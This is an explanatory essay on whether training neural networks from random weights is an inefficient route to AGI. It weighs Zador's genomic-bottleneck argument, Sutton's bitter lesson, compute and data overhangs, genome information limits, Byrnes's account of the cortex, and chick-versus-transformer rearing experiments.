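# Learning from Scratch and Innate Structure: How Inefficient Is Scaling as a Route to AGI, and What Would Follow

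## The argument and its terms

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Engineers normally start one with random settings, so its abilities come from its training data. This is called learning from scratch. Animals, however, are born with a brain that has a definite wiring plan, with reflexes, and with sensations they find pleasant or painful, all of which evolution produced. Innate structure is whatever a system has before it has any experience of its own.

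The contrast between learning from scratch and starting with innate structure belongs to the old dispute over nature and nurture. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts most neural-network researchers in the nurture camp. The contrast also matters in practice, because AI companies have pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people do, mostly by scaling. Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computation. Some researchers think that scaling up a learner that starts with nothing is a wasteful way to reach AGI, and that the waste is avoidable.

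1. Animals inherit useful functions from evolution.
2. A network that starts from random weights inherits nothing of the kind, so it must learn the same functions from data.
3. This costs extra data and extra compute (the computation that training uses up).
4. The extra cost is avoidable, because a better method exists and people can find it.
5. So the better method, once found, would release a jump in capability on hardware and data that already exist.

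Zador defends the claims about animals and about the inefficiency of learning from scratch, and he proposes brain-like wiring to reduce that inefficiency. The jump comes from a different literature, written mostly by people who forecast AI progress.

Someone can agree that animals inherit a great deal and that networks learn inefficiently, and still doubt that there is an efficient substitute for evolution. Zador himself credits evolution's success to the life experiences of quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. An engineer who wants the innate structure evolution produced without repeating that search needs a shortcut, and calling the inefficiency "avoidable" is a bet that one exists.

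### Weights, gradient descent and pre-training

A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a weight. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection it arrived on, adds up the results and passes a number on. In a network of N units where every unit connects to every other, Zador counts N² weights plus one threshold per unit, so a thousand units need about a million numbers. Once the engineers have fixed the layout, these numbers hold everything the network has learned.

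At the start the weights are random and the output is nonsense. Gradient descent then repeats one short procedure. The program runs some examples through the network and measures the error, or loss. It works out the gradient, which tells it, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

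new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

A toy network with a single weight w predicts y by multiplying w by x. If w starts at 1 and the training example is x = 2, y = 6, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves the weight to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.6 and the squared error has fallen to 5.76. Another step moves the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the right answer. A large network does this repeatedly for billions of weights at once.

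Zador illustrates why learning from scratch takes so much data by asking what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people say 10. But a curve with five adjustable numbers can pass exactly through those four points and then go to 42, or anywhere else, and nothing in the data rules it out. A learner that favours straight lines gets 10 immediately. This preference is a prior, or inductive bias, and a good one reduces the amount of data the learner needs. Every learner has some priors (the layout of a network is one), so "from scratch" describes only the weights. The rule that more weights require more data is also less strict than the puzzle suggests. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) lists as an open question why very large networks generalise better than small ones even though they have ample room to overfit, that is, to match their training examples but fail on new ones.

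Pre-training is the long first stage of training for a large language model. The model trains on text, mostly from the internet, by predicting each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The loss is high when the model gives the true next token a low probability, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Shorter stages of training on narrower material follow. These start from the pre-trained weights, so the model begins them with a strong prior. Pre-training still counts as learning from scratch because it starts from random weights and the model acquires that prior from data.

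The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pre-training fills the network with knowledge and, separately, builds internal circuits for problem-solving and for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. He calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a useful starting point for people who cannot rerun evolution itself.

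### Three things evolution may have supplied

"Inherit" in the first premise is ambiguous, and a good deal of disagreement comes from people who mean different things by it.

Evolution may have supplied finished functions. Karpathy's example is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has no time to learn this, so the ability must already be in its wiring. If most of what animals inherit is like this, a network has to learn much that animals are born with. But engineers can train the common functions once, in pre-training, and copy the weights into every later system, which no animal can do with what it has learned.

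Evolution may instead have supplied a learning rule, a procedure by which experience changes the connections in the brain, along with a general wiring plan for it to work on. Patel suggested to Karpathy that evolution provides the algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must encode some learning algorithms. This possibility is worse for current methods, because a poor learning rule requires more data for every new skill, including those learned after pre-training. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that catching up with evolution might justify a large pre-training run, but would not explain why a pre-trained model still needs so much data for each further skill.

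The remaining candidate is reward signals. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist, argued to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI researchers have neglected what a network is trained to do. Machine learning favours mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have produced many specific goals for different parts of the brain and different stages of growth. Marblestone draws on a model by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, which he describes in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex and a few other regions, starts out rather like a network with random weights. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and provides reflexes and rewards.

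Fear of spiders shows how the two parts could work together. The steering subsystem has a crude visual detector for small, dark things that skitter towards the body, and it triggers a flinch. A circuit in the learning subsystem learns to predict that flinch a moment in advance, using whatever concepts the animal has learned. In people, those concepts include the word "spider", so a sentence about spiders can eventually trigger the same reaction, although evolution never had to encode language. In this way, a few innate signals can steer behaviour in situations that no ancestor met.

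Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details. But if it is roughly right, the argument would have to change. Much of the brain would itself be learning from scratch, random weights would not be the main source of waste, and the place to look for improvement would be the training signals.

One ability can involve more than one of these possibilities. Zador gives the example of "place cells", neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular spot. Young rats have an innate tendency to form these cells but learn the map that the cells form. Some evidence also distinguishes the possibilities better than other evidence. A newborn that does something untaught has a finished function, but an adult who learns a new game quickly might owe that to an inherited learning rule, innate curiosity, or years of earlier experience.

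The gap in learning efficiency between animals and networks can also look enormous or modest depending on which processes are compared. Evolution is a slow outer loop that shapes learners, and the learning each animal does in its own life is a fast inner loop. Gwern observes more generally, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, that a slow, sample-inefficient outer process can train a fast, sample-efficient inner one. Zador thinks that training a network has to do what both loops do, and that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as supervised learning. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes, in order to criticise it, a version of the analogy in which gradient descent plays the part of evolution and the trained model is the inner algorithm. In that version, a child's learning corresponds to what a trained model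 does with a few examples in its prompt, and pre-training is left out of the comparison.

### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

Data and compute are different quantities, and a learner can use less of one by using more of the other. The premise about resource use groups them together, as people often do. For instance, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* defines software progress as getting the same capabilities from less of both.

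Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little calculation it needs. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an algorithm with a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2 reaches the same loss with half the compute.

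Here are three invented learners that all reach the same accuracy.

| Learner | Examples | Passes over each | FLOP per example per pass | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| B | 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 5 billion |
| C | 10,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 50 million |

B needs a hundredth of A's data but five times the compute, because it goes over its few examples repeatedly. C needs a hundredth of A's data and a twentieth of A's compute. The full argument requires something like C, but it is not obvious that human-like learning would resemble C rather than B. One commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects that whatever present algorithms lack will need more compute of some form, though they allow that this may be a failure of imagination.

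Inefficient training is not always a reason to change method. Patel points out in his 2026 essay that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so training can be extremely inefficient by human standards and still make money. This approach works for common tasks, but less well where data are scarce or where the job keeps presenting problems that nobody could train for in advance.

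### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern several times. Researchers put their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but later stops helping and even gets in the way. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

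In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go and computer vision, and attributes it to the falling price of computation. During one research project the available compute hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to improve a program. Slightly later there is vastly more compute, and programs that can use it outperform those built on human knowledge. He concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world, and leave out ready-made ideas about space, objects or symmetries.

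According to the scaling hypothesis, as Gwern states it, intelligence is simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. If that is right, the inefficiency of learning from scratch may be real but not worth much effort to avoid.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" generalizes from the history of AI, in which computation kept getting cheaper. He doesn't claim that data gets cheaper too, so a shortage of data could make priors valuable again even if everything he says about computation is true.

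Knowledge that programmers write in also differs from structure that evolution found. Programmers can only write down what they think they know about chess or speech, whereas evolution had no theory and simply tried variants and kept what worked. That makes evolution a search, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. In *Where the bitter lesson ends*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2024), agrees that a driving program should not mention traffic cones, since human DNA doesn't. He then asks why it is acceptable to hard-code even what evolution found when one could evolve a driving agent instead.

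Someone can accept Sutton's history and still think that starting from random weights throws away the result of a very long evolutionary search. That result is hard to recover. Engineers could run a new evolutionary search, which would take a lot of compute. They could try to read the structure out of real brains, which Zador hopes new methods of mapping neural wiring will allow. Or they could write down their best guess at the structure, but that guess would be human knowledge, so Sutton's warning would fully apply. Marblestone mentions a project, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas, to build vision systems that assume from the start that objects are bounded by surfaces, which is very close to what Sutton advises against.

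A better general learning rule, by contrast, would be a meta-method in Sutton's sense. A reader commenting on a 2026 Econlib essay about Sutton likewise says that calling for better learning algorithms does not refute the bitter lesson. Training signals are harder to classify. Marblestone thinks AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but that neuroscience can still teach it something about what to train on.

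### Compute overhang and data overhang

The last premise needs a reason why a better method would bring a jump in capability and not just cheaper training. The usual reason is an overhang, a stock of existing resources that a new method could suddenly use better.

A compute overhang exists when the world has more hardware than a better algorithm would need. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* similarly defines it as a situation where new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and then someone finds a method that needs a hundredth of the compute. The company could make an equally good model in a day, or run the new method for the full 100 days and get a model that would previously have taken a hundred times as much hardware.

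Other writers use the term differently. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* is about running AI systems, not training them. It says that if there is enough hardware to run many powerful AIs when the software arrives, many more will soon follow the first. *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that the term has no agreed definition, and suggests that the best candidate is how much the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. This room for scaling can be large even if nobody ever finds a better algorithm.

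A data overhang exists when a better learner could extract much more from existing data than present learners do. It can occur without a compute overhang. Learner B in the table would learn far more from existing text than A does, but it would need more hardware to do so, and its arrival might cause a rush to buy chips before it caused a jump in capability.

An earlier version of the idea appears in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the book, summarises his suggestion that a smart AI might improve very fast by reading the whole internet, since civilisation has already produced the content. In the discussion of the post, one participant asked why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models have since read much of it, so a data overhang today has to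 consist mainly of text that models have read but learned too little from. Another participant suggested that the right algorithm might be so unlike present methods that it does nothing useful until it suddenly works. The same person added that the overhang would then no longer explain the jump, and that the algorithm's sudden arrival would need its own explanation.

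## How much a genome can specify

Many young animals can do things they have had no time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, a squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months, and a spider is born ready to hunt. Zador contrasts these animals with a system for answering questions about pictures, trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need about four months to get that many answers.

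One common reply is that children learn mostly from unlabelled data, which the senses supply in large amounts. Zador accepts that a powerful method for learning from such data may exist. But a newborn spider has had hardly any data, labelled or unlabelled, so he concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and much less from clever learning.

Animal experiments suggest that some behaviors and preferences are innate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in the length and complexity of their tunnels. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them.

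Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect this. Suppose one species is at 98% of its adult performance at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of learning to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the first month and it can breed sooner. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to better adult performance, as it can when the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

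Zador's claim about "most animal behaviour" includes the behaviour of many insects, and he calls humans an outlier because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. His evidence is therefore strongest for animals such as insects, which AI companies are least interested in imitating.

### Counting the bits

If behaviour comes from the genome, the genome has to influence how the brain is wired, but it is small compared with the brain. DNA is a string of four kinds of nucleotide, so each nucleotide can carry at most 2 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, so it can carry at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to about a gigabyte.

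He assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. Listing every connection would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not including the connections' strengths.

(3.7 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 620,000

Zador says that the genome falls short by at least six orders of magnitude. His round figures give about 5.8, but he says that neurons have more than 1,000 connections each, and 2,000 would raise the ratio above a million. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the gap at five to six orders of magnitude for the human cortex alone. By any of these estimates, the genome is too small to list the brain's connections.

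In a very simple animal, the genome could specify every connection between neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with an entry for every possible pair would have about 91,000 entries, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. The worm's wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next within an inbred strain. The human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has hundreds of millions of times as many neurons.

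Large AI models fall between the genome and the brain. The table assumes a model with a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights), each stored in 16 bits, a common format.

| What is stored | Bits | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 1 |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1.6 × 10¹³ | about 2,700 |
| List of the brain's connections | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 620,000 |

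A model's weights are the result of its training, so they correspond to the wiring of an adult brain. The genome corresponds to what engineers specify before training: the layout of the network, the learning rule and an instruction to fill the weights with random numbers. All of that fits in a fairly small program. An animal may well inherit more than a network does, even though its genome is far smaller than the finished model.

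The 750 megabytes is also an upper limit. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, report that at least 7% of the human genome is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there typically reduce fitness. They use a slightly lower figure of about 700 megabytes for the whole genome, so 7% is 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 English books. Only some of that can concern the brain.

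However, they warn against trusting such counts. In one standard model of evolution, the effect of every site in the genome can depend on every other site. In this model, a random genome of 5 million sites stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change does harm. Every site is then under purifying selection, so the count gives 10 million bits, even though almost all of the sequence is as random as when it started.

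So the genome must contain rules for growing a brain. A rule can be much shorter than the structure it produces. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" will wire a grid of any size. It is much less obvious that a short rule can wire a circuit with a specific skill, such as building a spider's web.

Zador calls this restriction the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it helps. A tight limit may force the genome to keep only wiring rules that work in many situations, much as a preference for straight lines stops a learner from overfitting. Evolution could apparently have used more DNA, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours. This is weak evidence, because a longer genome need not contain more instructions, but an experiment can test the general idea.

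### A small network that generates a large one

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues built an artificial version of the bottleneck. A small network represents the genome and generates the weights of a large network, which represents the brain.

Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, which is ten digits long in the simplest experiment. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights. The labels represent the molecular tags that growing nerve fibres use to find their targets. For neurons that receive an image, the label gives the position of a pixel, so the small network can learn rules about regions of the image without storing each weight separately.

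The training works as follows:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly on a task.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights from the labels. It has too few parameters to memorise them, so it can capture only their regularities.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's approximation. (For the deeper network, the researchers phased this in gradually, because weights from an untrained small network made learning impossible.)
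4. Train the large network again from there, and repeat the cycle. The image experiments used 500 rounds.

Each round starts from weights that the small network can express, so over many rounds the large network moves towards solutions that work well and compress well. At the end, the researchers use the small network to generate a new large network and test it before training it.

They tried this first on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Random guessing scores 10% on both.

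| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Fewer than 2,000 numbers were enough to generate a network that classified digits almost as well as a fully trained one. As a control, the researchers shuffled the generated weights, keeping their values but changing their positions. Accuracy fell to chance, so the network's performance depended on how the weights were arranged. The shuffled network still learned markedly faster than an ordinary random one. Part of the benefit evidently came from having a good mix of weight values, which is much simpler to inherit than a circuit.

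The method also worked when a network learned from rewards. The large network that played the video game BeamRider had 3.3 million parameters. A version compressed 492-fold played almost as well without further training as the original did after training, and performance held at compression of up to about 3,500-fold. Results for Space Invaders were similar.

HalfCheetah, in which a simulated animal must run forwards, was a smaller test. Its network had only 6,092 parameters, and the main results used 4.9-fold compression. The compressed network again started close to full performance and ran normally, whereas networks trained from random weights often earned their reward by tumbling or by gliding on their backs. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed network did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts. An uncompressed network that had learned under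 normal gravity adapted much more slowly, because it had to unlearn these ways of moving.

### What the compressed networks could not do

The researchers had hoped that compression would preserve general knowledge that helps with new tasks, but on their first attempt it didn't. They used the small network trained on digits to set the initial weights of a large network, which they then trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The large network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The researchers suspect that the digit task was too simple to require general knowledge about images.

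Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers went better. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the new training images. Copying all the CIFAR-10 weights reduced this to one pass, and generating them from the small network worked equally well with 1/92 as many numbers. Generated weights did better than copied ones only when the researchers transferred the early layers alone, which detect simple features. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes using generated weights, compared with 4.8 using copied ones. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights.

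On the original CIFAR-10 task, compressed networks started at a higher level but learned no faster from there. Their learning curve matches the ordinary one when shifted to start at the same level of performance. This surprised Shuvaev and colleagues, and it matters for the case against scaling because a network that starts well on one task has inherited a finished function, which doesn't in itself make future learning more efficient. That would take a better learning rule or a prior that helps with many tasks, and the evidence for either here is limited to the early image layers and the cheetah under heavier gravity.

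The method also doesn't reduce the training needed to find the first solution, because researchers have to train the large network to obtain the small one. For MNIST, each of the 500 rounds used a sixth of the training images, or about 83 full passes in total, while ordinary training reached 98% in about 20 passes. For CIFAR-10, each round used ten full passes, or 5,000 in total. Engineers who have already trained a network can copy its weights, so compressing them is worthwhile mainly if the compressed version generalises better.

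Evolution couldn't have used this procedure, because the trained weights directly change the small network, as though a parent's learning altered the genes it passed on. The researchers acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, and they used gradient descent instead of natural selection to save time. Their experiment shows that compact instructions for working circuits exist, but not how easily natural selection could find them.

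The highest compression that preserved performance was about 3,500-fold, far below the roughly 620,000-fold that the human brain would need. In principle the ratio can keep growing, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label. But high compression of a small image classifier is less surprising than it sounds, because standard pruning methods can delete 90% of an artificial network's weights with little loss of accuracy, as Shuvaev and colleagues note.

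### How fast selection can add information

A genome's capacity limits what can be inherited, and so does the speed at which natural selection can fill it with useful information. In the 1950s, J. B. S. Haldane showed that spreading a new gene variant through a whole population takes a certain number of deaths, however strong the selection is. The geneticist Motoo Kimura later equated this number of deaths with the information the population gains, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts.

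If a pair of animals has four offspring and two survive to replace them, selection has kept half the offspring, which provides one bit of information. With eight offspring, it could provide two bits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a limit of this form that Worden first published in 1995. If a pair has N offspring on average, the long-run gain is at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation for all parts of the body combined.

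Worden counts only information that shows up in the animal. A species in which every animal has blue eyes has one more bit than a species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown. He estimates that animals with complex brains have gone through about 100 million generations. If brain design gained a tenth of a bit per generation, an illustrative guess, the total is 10 million bits. Worden treats this as a rough upper limit for any animal brain.

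Ten million bits is only 1.25 megabytes. At 16 bits per number, that is just about enough to store the large network that Shuvaev and colleagues used to read handwritten digits.

The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher limit in 1999. In his model of sexual reproduction, a genome of G bits could gain around √G bits per generation, perhaps 10,000 bits for humans. The model assumes that fitness is the sum of independent contributions from each part of the genome. Worden objects that biology rarely works like that, since a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme in it fails. He also admits that his own proof was not rigorous.

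Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, offer a more general treatment. They measure information by comparing how likely each outcome is with selection (ψ) and without it (φ):

D = Σ ψ × log₂(ψ/φ)

If a site in the genome would be equally likely to hold any of the four nucleotides without selection, and selection guarantees one of them, then D is 1 × log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If selection changes the probabilities only slightly, D is a small fraction of a bit, but these fractions can add up over thousands of sites.

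They then prove a limit on the gain per generation:

gain in bits ≤ k × population size × C

Here k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequal the expected numbers of offspring are across the population. Earlier limits in effect left out the population size. They came from models that ignored chance, in which selection steadily spreads a variant through the whole population, using a lot of selection for each bit. Selecting weakly on many sites at once uses far less per bit.

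Hledík and colleagues give an example with a population of 10,000, k = 2 and a modest cost of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would add up to 600 million bits, or a tenth of the human genome's capacity. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and costly, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

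The choice between these limits matters a great deal to geneticists but much less to the question of wiring. Ten million and 600 million bits both fit easily in the genome and are tiny compared with 3.7 × 10¹⁵, so under either limit the description of the brain that animals inherit is short.

That doesn't make it easy to rediscover. Worden considers an adaptation that requires 40 bits, such as a new sense organ. The chance of getting all 40 right at random is about one in a trillion, so evolution has to assemble it in stages, each useful by itself. Even if engineers knew that the design of the brain took 10 million bits, they would still have to find the right value for each bit.

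### Byrnes's reading: a cortex that starts close to random

Steve Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He also argues from the genome's small size, but reaches a very different view of the cortex. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its output is initially no more useful to the animal than chance and becomes useful through learning during the animal's life. This part includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum.

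He thinks the cortex inherits rules for changing its connections and producing output, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age, so it is not a blank slate. The steering subsystem, in the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies the signals that train the cortex. On this account, the genome doesn't have to contain a compressed description of a finished cortical circuit, because the cortex has no such circuit at birth.

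Byrnes complains that Zador weighs learning against innateness for the whole brain and never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in this respect. Some of Zador's examples fit either account. Zador mentions that mice react defensively to a looming shape, which may protect them from birds of prey. Byrnes uses the same example and points out that the circuit that detects the bird and the one that makes the mouse run are both in the brainstem.

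The evidence from burrowing mice is less decisive than it looks. Fostering shows that a pup doesn't learn its burrow from its mother, but the pup could still learn from an innate signal. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognise good song but not to produce it, and that learns to sing by trial and error, judging its own attempts. A mouse might likewise dig until a burrow feels right. The behaviour would then be innate in the ordinary sense, even though the circuit that produces it had learned from scratch.

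Byrnes also has some positive evidence. Adult humans have about 50 billion granule cells in the cerebellum, more than half of all their neurons, and these cells appear to mix incoming signals in many different combinations. He thinks their exact connections are random at a small scale. Genetically identical fruit flies, for instance, differ in the wiring of cells that seem to do a similar job. If nobody can predict which cell will carry which mixture, whatever reads those cells has to learn what their signals mean.

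He also argues that the cortex handles vision, speech, movement and planning with circuits that look much alike, which a single learning method fed with different inputs would explain. Zador notices the same similarity between visual and auditory cortex, and takes this as a sign that the bottleneck favours general-purpose wiring. Their views here are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both think the genome supplies general rules. They differ over whether those rules produce working cortical circuits before any learning.

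Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from having explained many facts about the brain by assuming his hypothesis is true. That gives other people less reason to believe it than he has. He is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, since few of them ask the question in this form.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome, which is small, so there is probably a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have yet to find. He expects it to need little computing power. But 750 megabytes would be an enormous computer program, so the genome's size alone doesn't show that the algorithm is simple. Worden's limit of 10 million bits would support the claim better, if it holds.

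### Testing the two readings

Genome size can't settle the disagreement, because a small genome doesn't imply that the cortex starts out random. Shuvaev and colleagues produced working networks from very short descriptions. A newborn's skills don't show that its cortex is already working either, since they may come from the brainstem. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that in human babies the cortex has no control of eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond.

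Recordings from the cortex provide more direct evidence. A commenter on Byrnes's post mentions experiments on animals that had never seen anything because researchers had kept their eyelids closed. Neurons in their visual cortex still responded to edges at particular angles, and the inputs from the eyes already formed an orderly map. The commenter asks why evolution would leave the cortex to discover edges, since they have been around for as long as eyes have.

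A short description can also produce edge detectors. The features of Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed digit network resembled edge filters, while those of an uncompressed network looked more like templates for particular digits.

Byrnes has a possible answer, because he allows for learning before birth. Waves of activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and he suggests that they could act as artificial training data. The cortex might then have learned about edges from them. Recording from animals after blocking the waves would test this more directly than recording from animals that have only been kept from seeing.

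If the waves do train the cortex, it is hard to say what "learning from scratch" excludes, because the genome would supply both the learner and its first training data, which comes close to specifying the result. The commenter makes a related point by asking whether a brain counts as initialised when the first synapses form, when surplus cells have died off, or at birth. For a comparison with artificial networks, it may be enough that the animal opens its eyes with useful visual features, acquired without any data from the outside world. Zador's claim that animals start with an advantage holds in this case, whichever mechanism produced those features.

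The commenter also doubts that anything could learn everything from random connections in the time an animal has. Byrnes replies by pointing to convolutional networks, which apply the same local pattern detectors across a whole picture. They start from random weights, but this layout lets them learn from images much more readily than networks without it. The commenter eventually grants that a program that learns from scratch could come to work much like a cortex, though it might take longer without evolution's shortcuts. How much longer depends on how much experience those shortcuts save, and we can't work that out from the size of the genome or the speed of selection.

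## Newborn chicks and fly circuits

One way to find out how much experience evolution's shortcuts save is to give an animal and a network the same experience and compare what they learn. In the usual comparisons, a vision network typically trains on a huge collection of photographs while a young animal looks at whatever is around it, so a difference in ability could come from the learner or from the data. Justin and Samantha Wood, at Indiana University Bloomington, avoid this problem by controlling everything a newborn animal sees, a method called controlled rearing.

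They use domestic chicks, which can be raised without a parent. Monkeys, rats and pigeons all need parental care, and *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that a newborn could learn a lot from looking at its parent. Chicks also walk on their first day. According to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, birds and mammals process sensory input with similar circuits, although birds arrange them in clusters and mammals in layers.

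Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test what a chick recognises without training it. They show the familiar object on one screen and a new object on another, and measure how long the chick spends near each.

Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for comparing object segmentation*, use data from an experiment of this kind that the Woods published in 2021. The Woods hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with a display on two of its walls. For five days the chick saw a single object, turning once every 15 seconds in front of a single background. The Woods then showed it the object on new backgrounds and from angles 30 or 60 degrees away from the original, next to an object it had never seen. They scored each chick like this:

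score = time near familiar object ÷ (time near familiar object + time near new object)

A chick that can't tell the objects apart should score about 50%. The chicks scored well above that with every combination of backgrounds and at every angle. The object had never appeared without its background, so a learner that only records which features occur together should have treated the two as one thing.

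### A transformer in the chick's chamber

In 2023 the group gave similar visual experience to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It lacks a convolutional network's built-in local detectors, so it starts with fewer priors about images. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, summarise the 2023 result and use the same approach for a harder question:

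1. Build a virtual copy of the chamber in a video-game engine.
2. Move a simulated chick around in it, turning its head, and record what it would see. The 2025 experiment collected 80,000 images.
3. Train a transformer on the images, starting from random weights.
4. Freeze the weights and show the transformer the objects that the real chicks saw in their tests.

The transformer turns each unlabeled image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training adjusts the weights so that images from the same 300 milliseconds get similar embeddings and images from different moments get dissimilar ones. An object turns only slightly in 300 milliseconds, so each view gets an embedding close to that of the next, and a series of these views can connect the front of the object to its side.

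In the 2023 experiment, transformers trained in this way learned to recognise an object from new angles, as the chicks had. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks need far more visual data because they inherit nothing. If inheriting nothing were a major handicap here, the transformers should have failed with an amount of experience that was enough for a chick. The training method takes three images per 300 milliseconds, so 80,000 images would be a little over two hours of viewing, whereas a chick in these experiments spends days with its object. The system in Zador's comparison had to answer questions about pictures, which no chick can do, so some of the apparent need for more data comes from training networks to do more.

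The premise is about compute as well as data. In a related experiment from 2026, the group made 100 training passes over the same images. A network that reaches a chick's level by repetition uses less data but more compute, like learner B in the earlier table.

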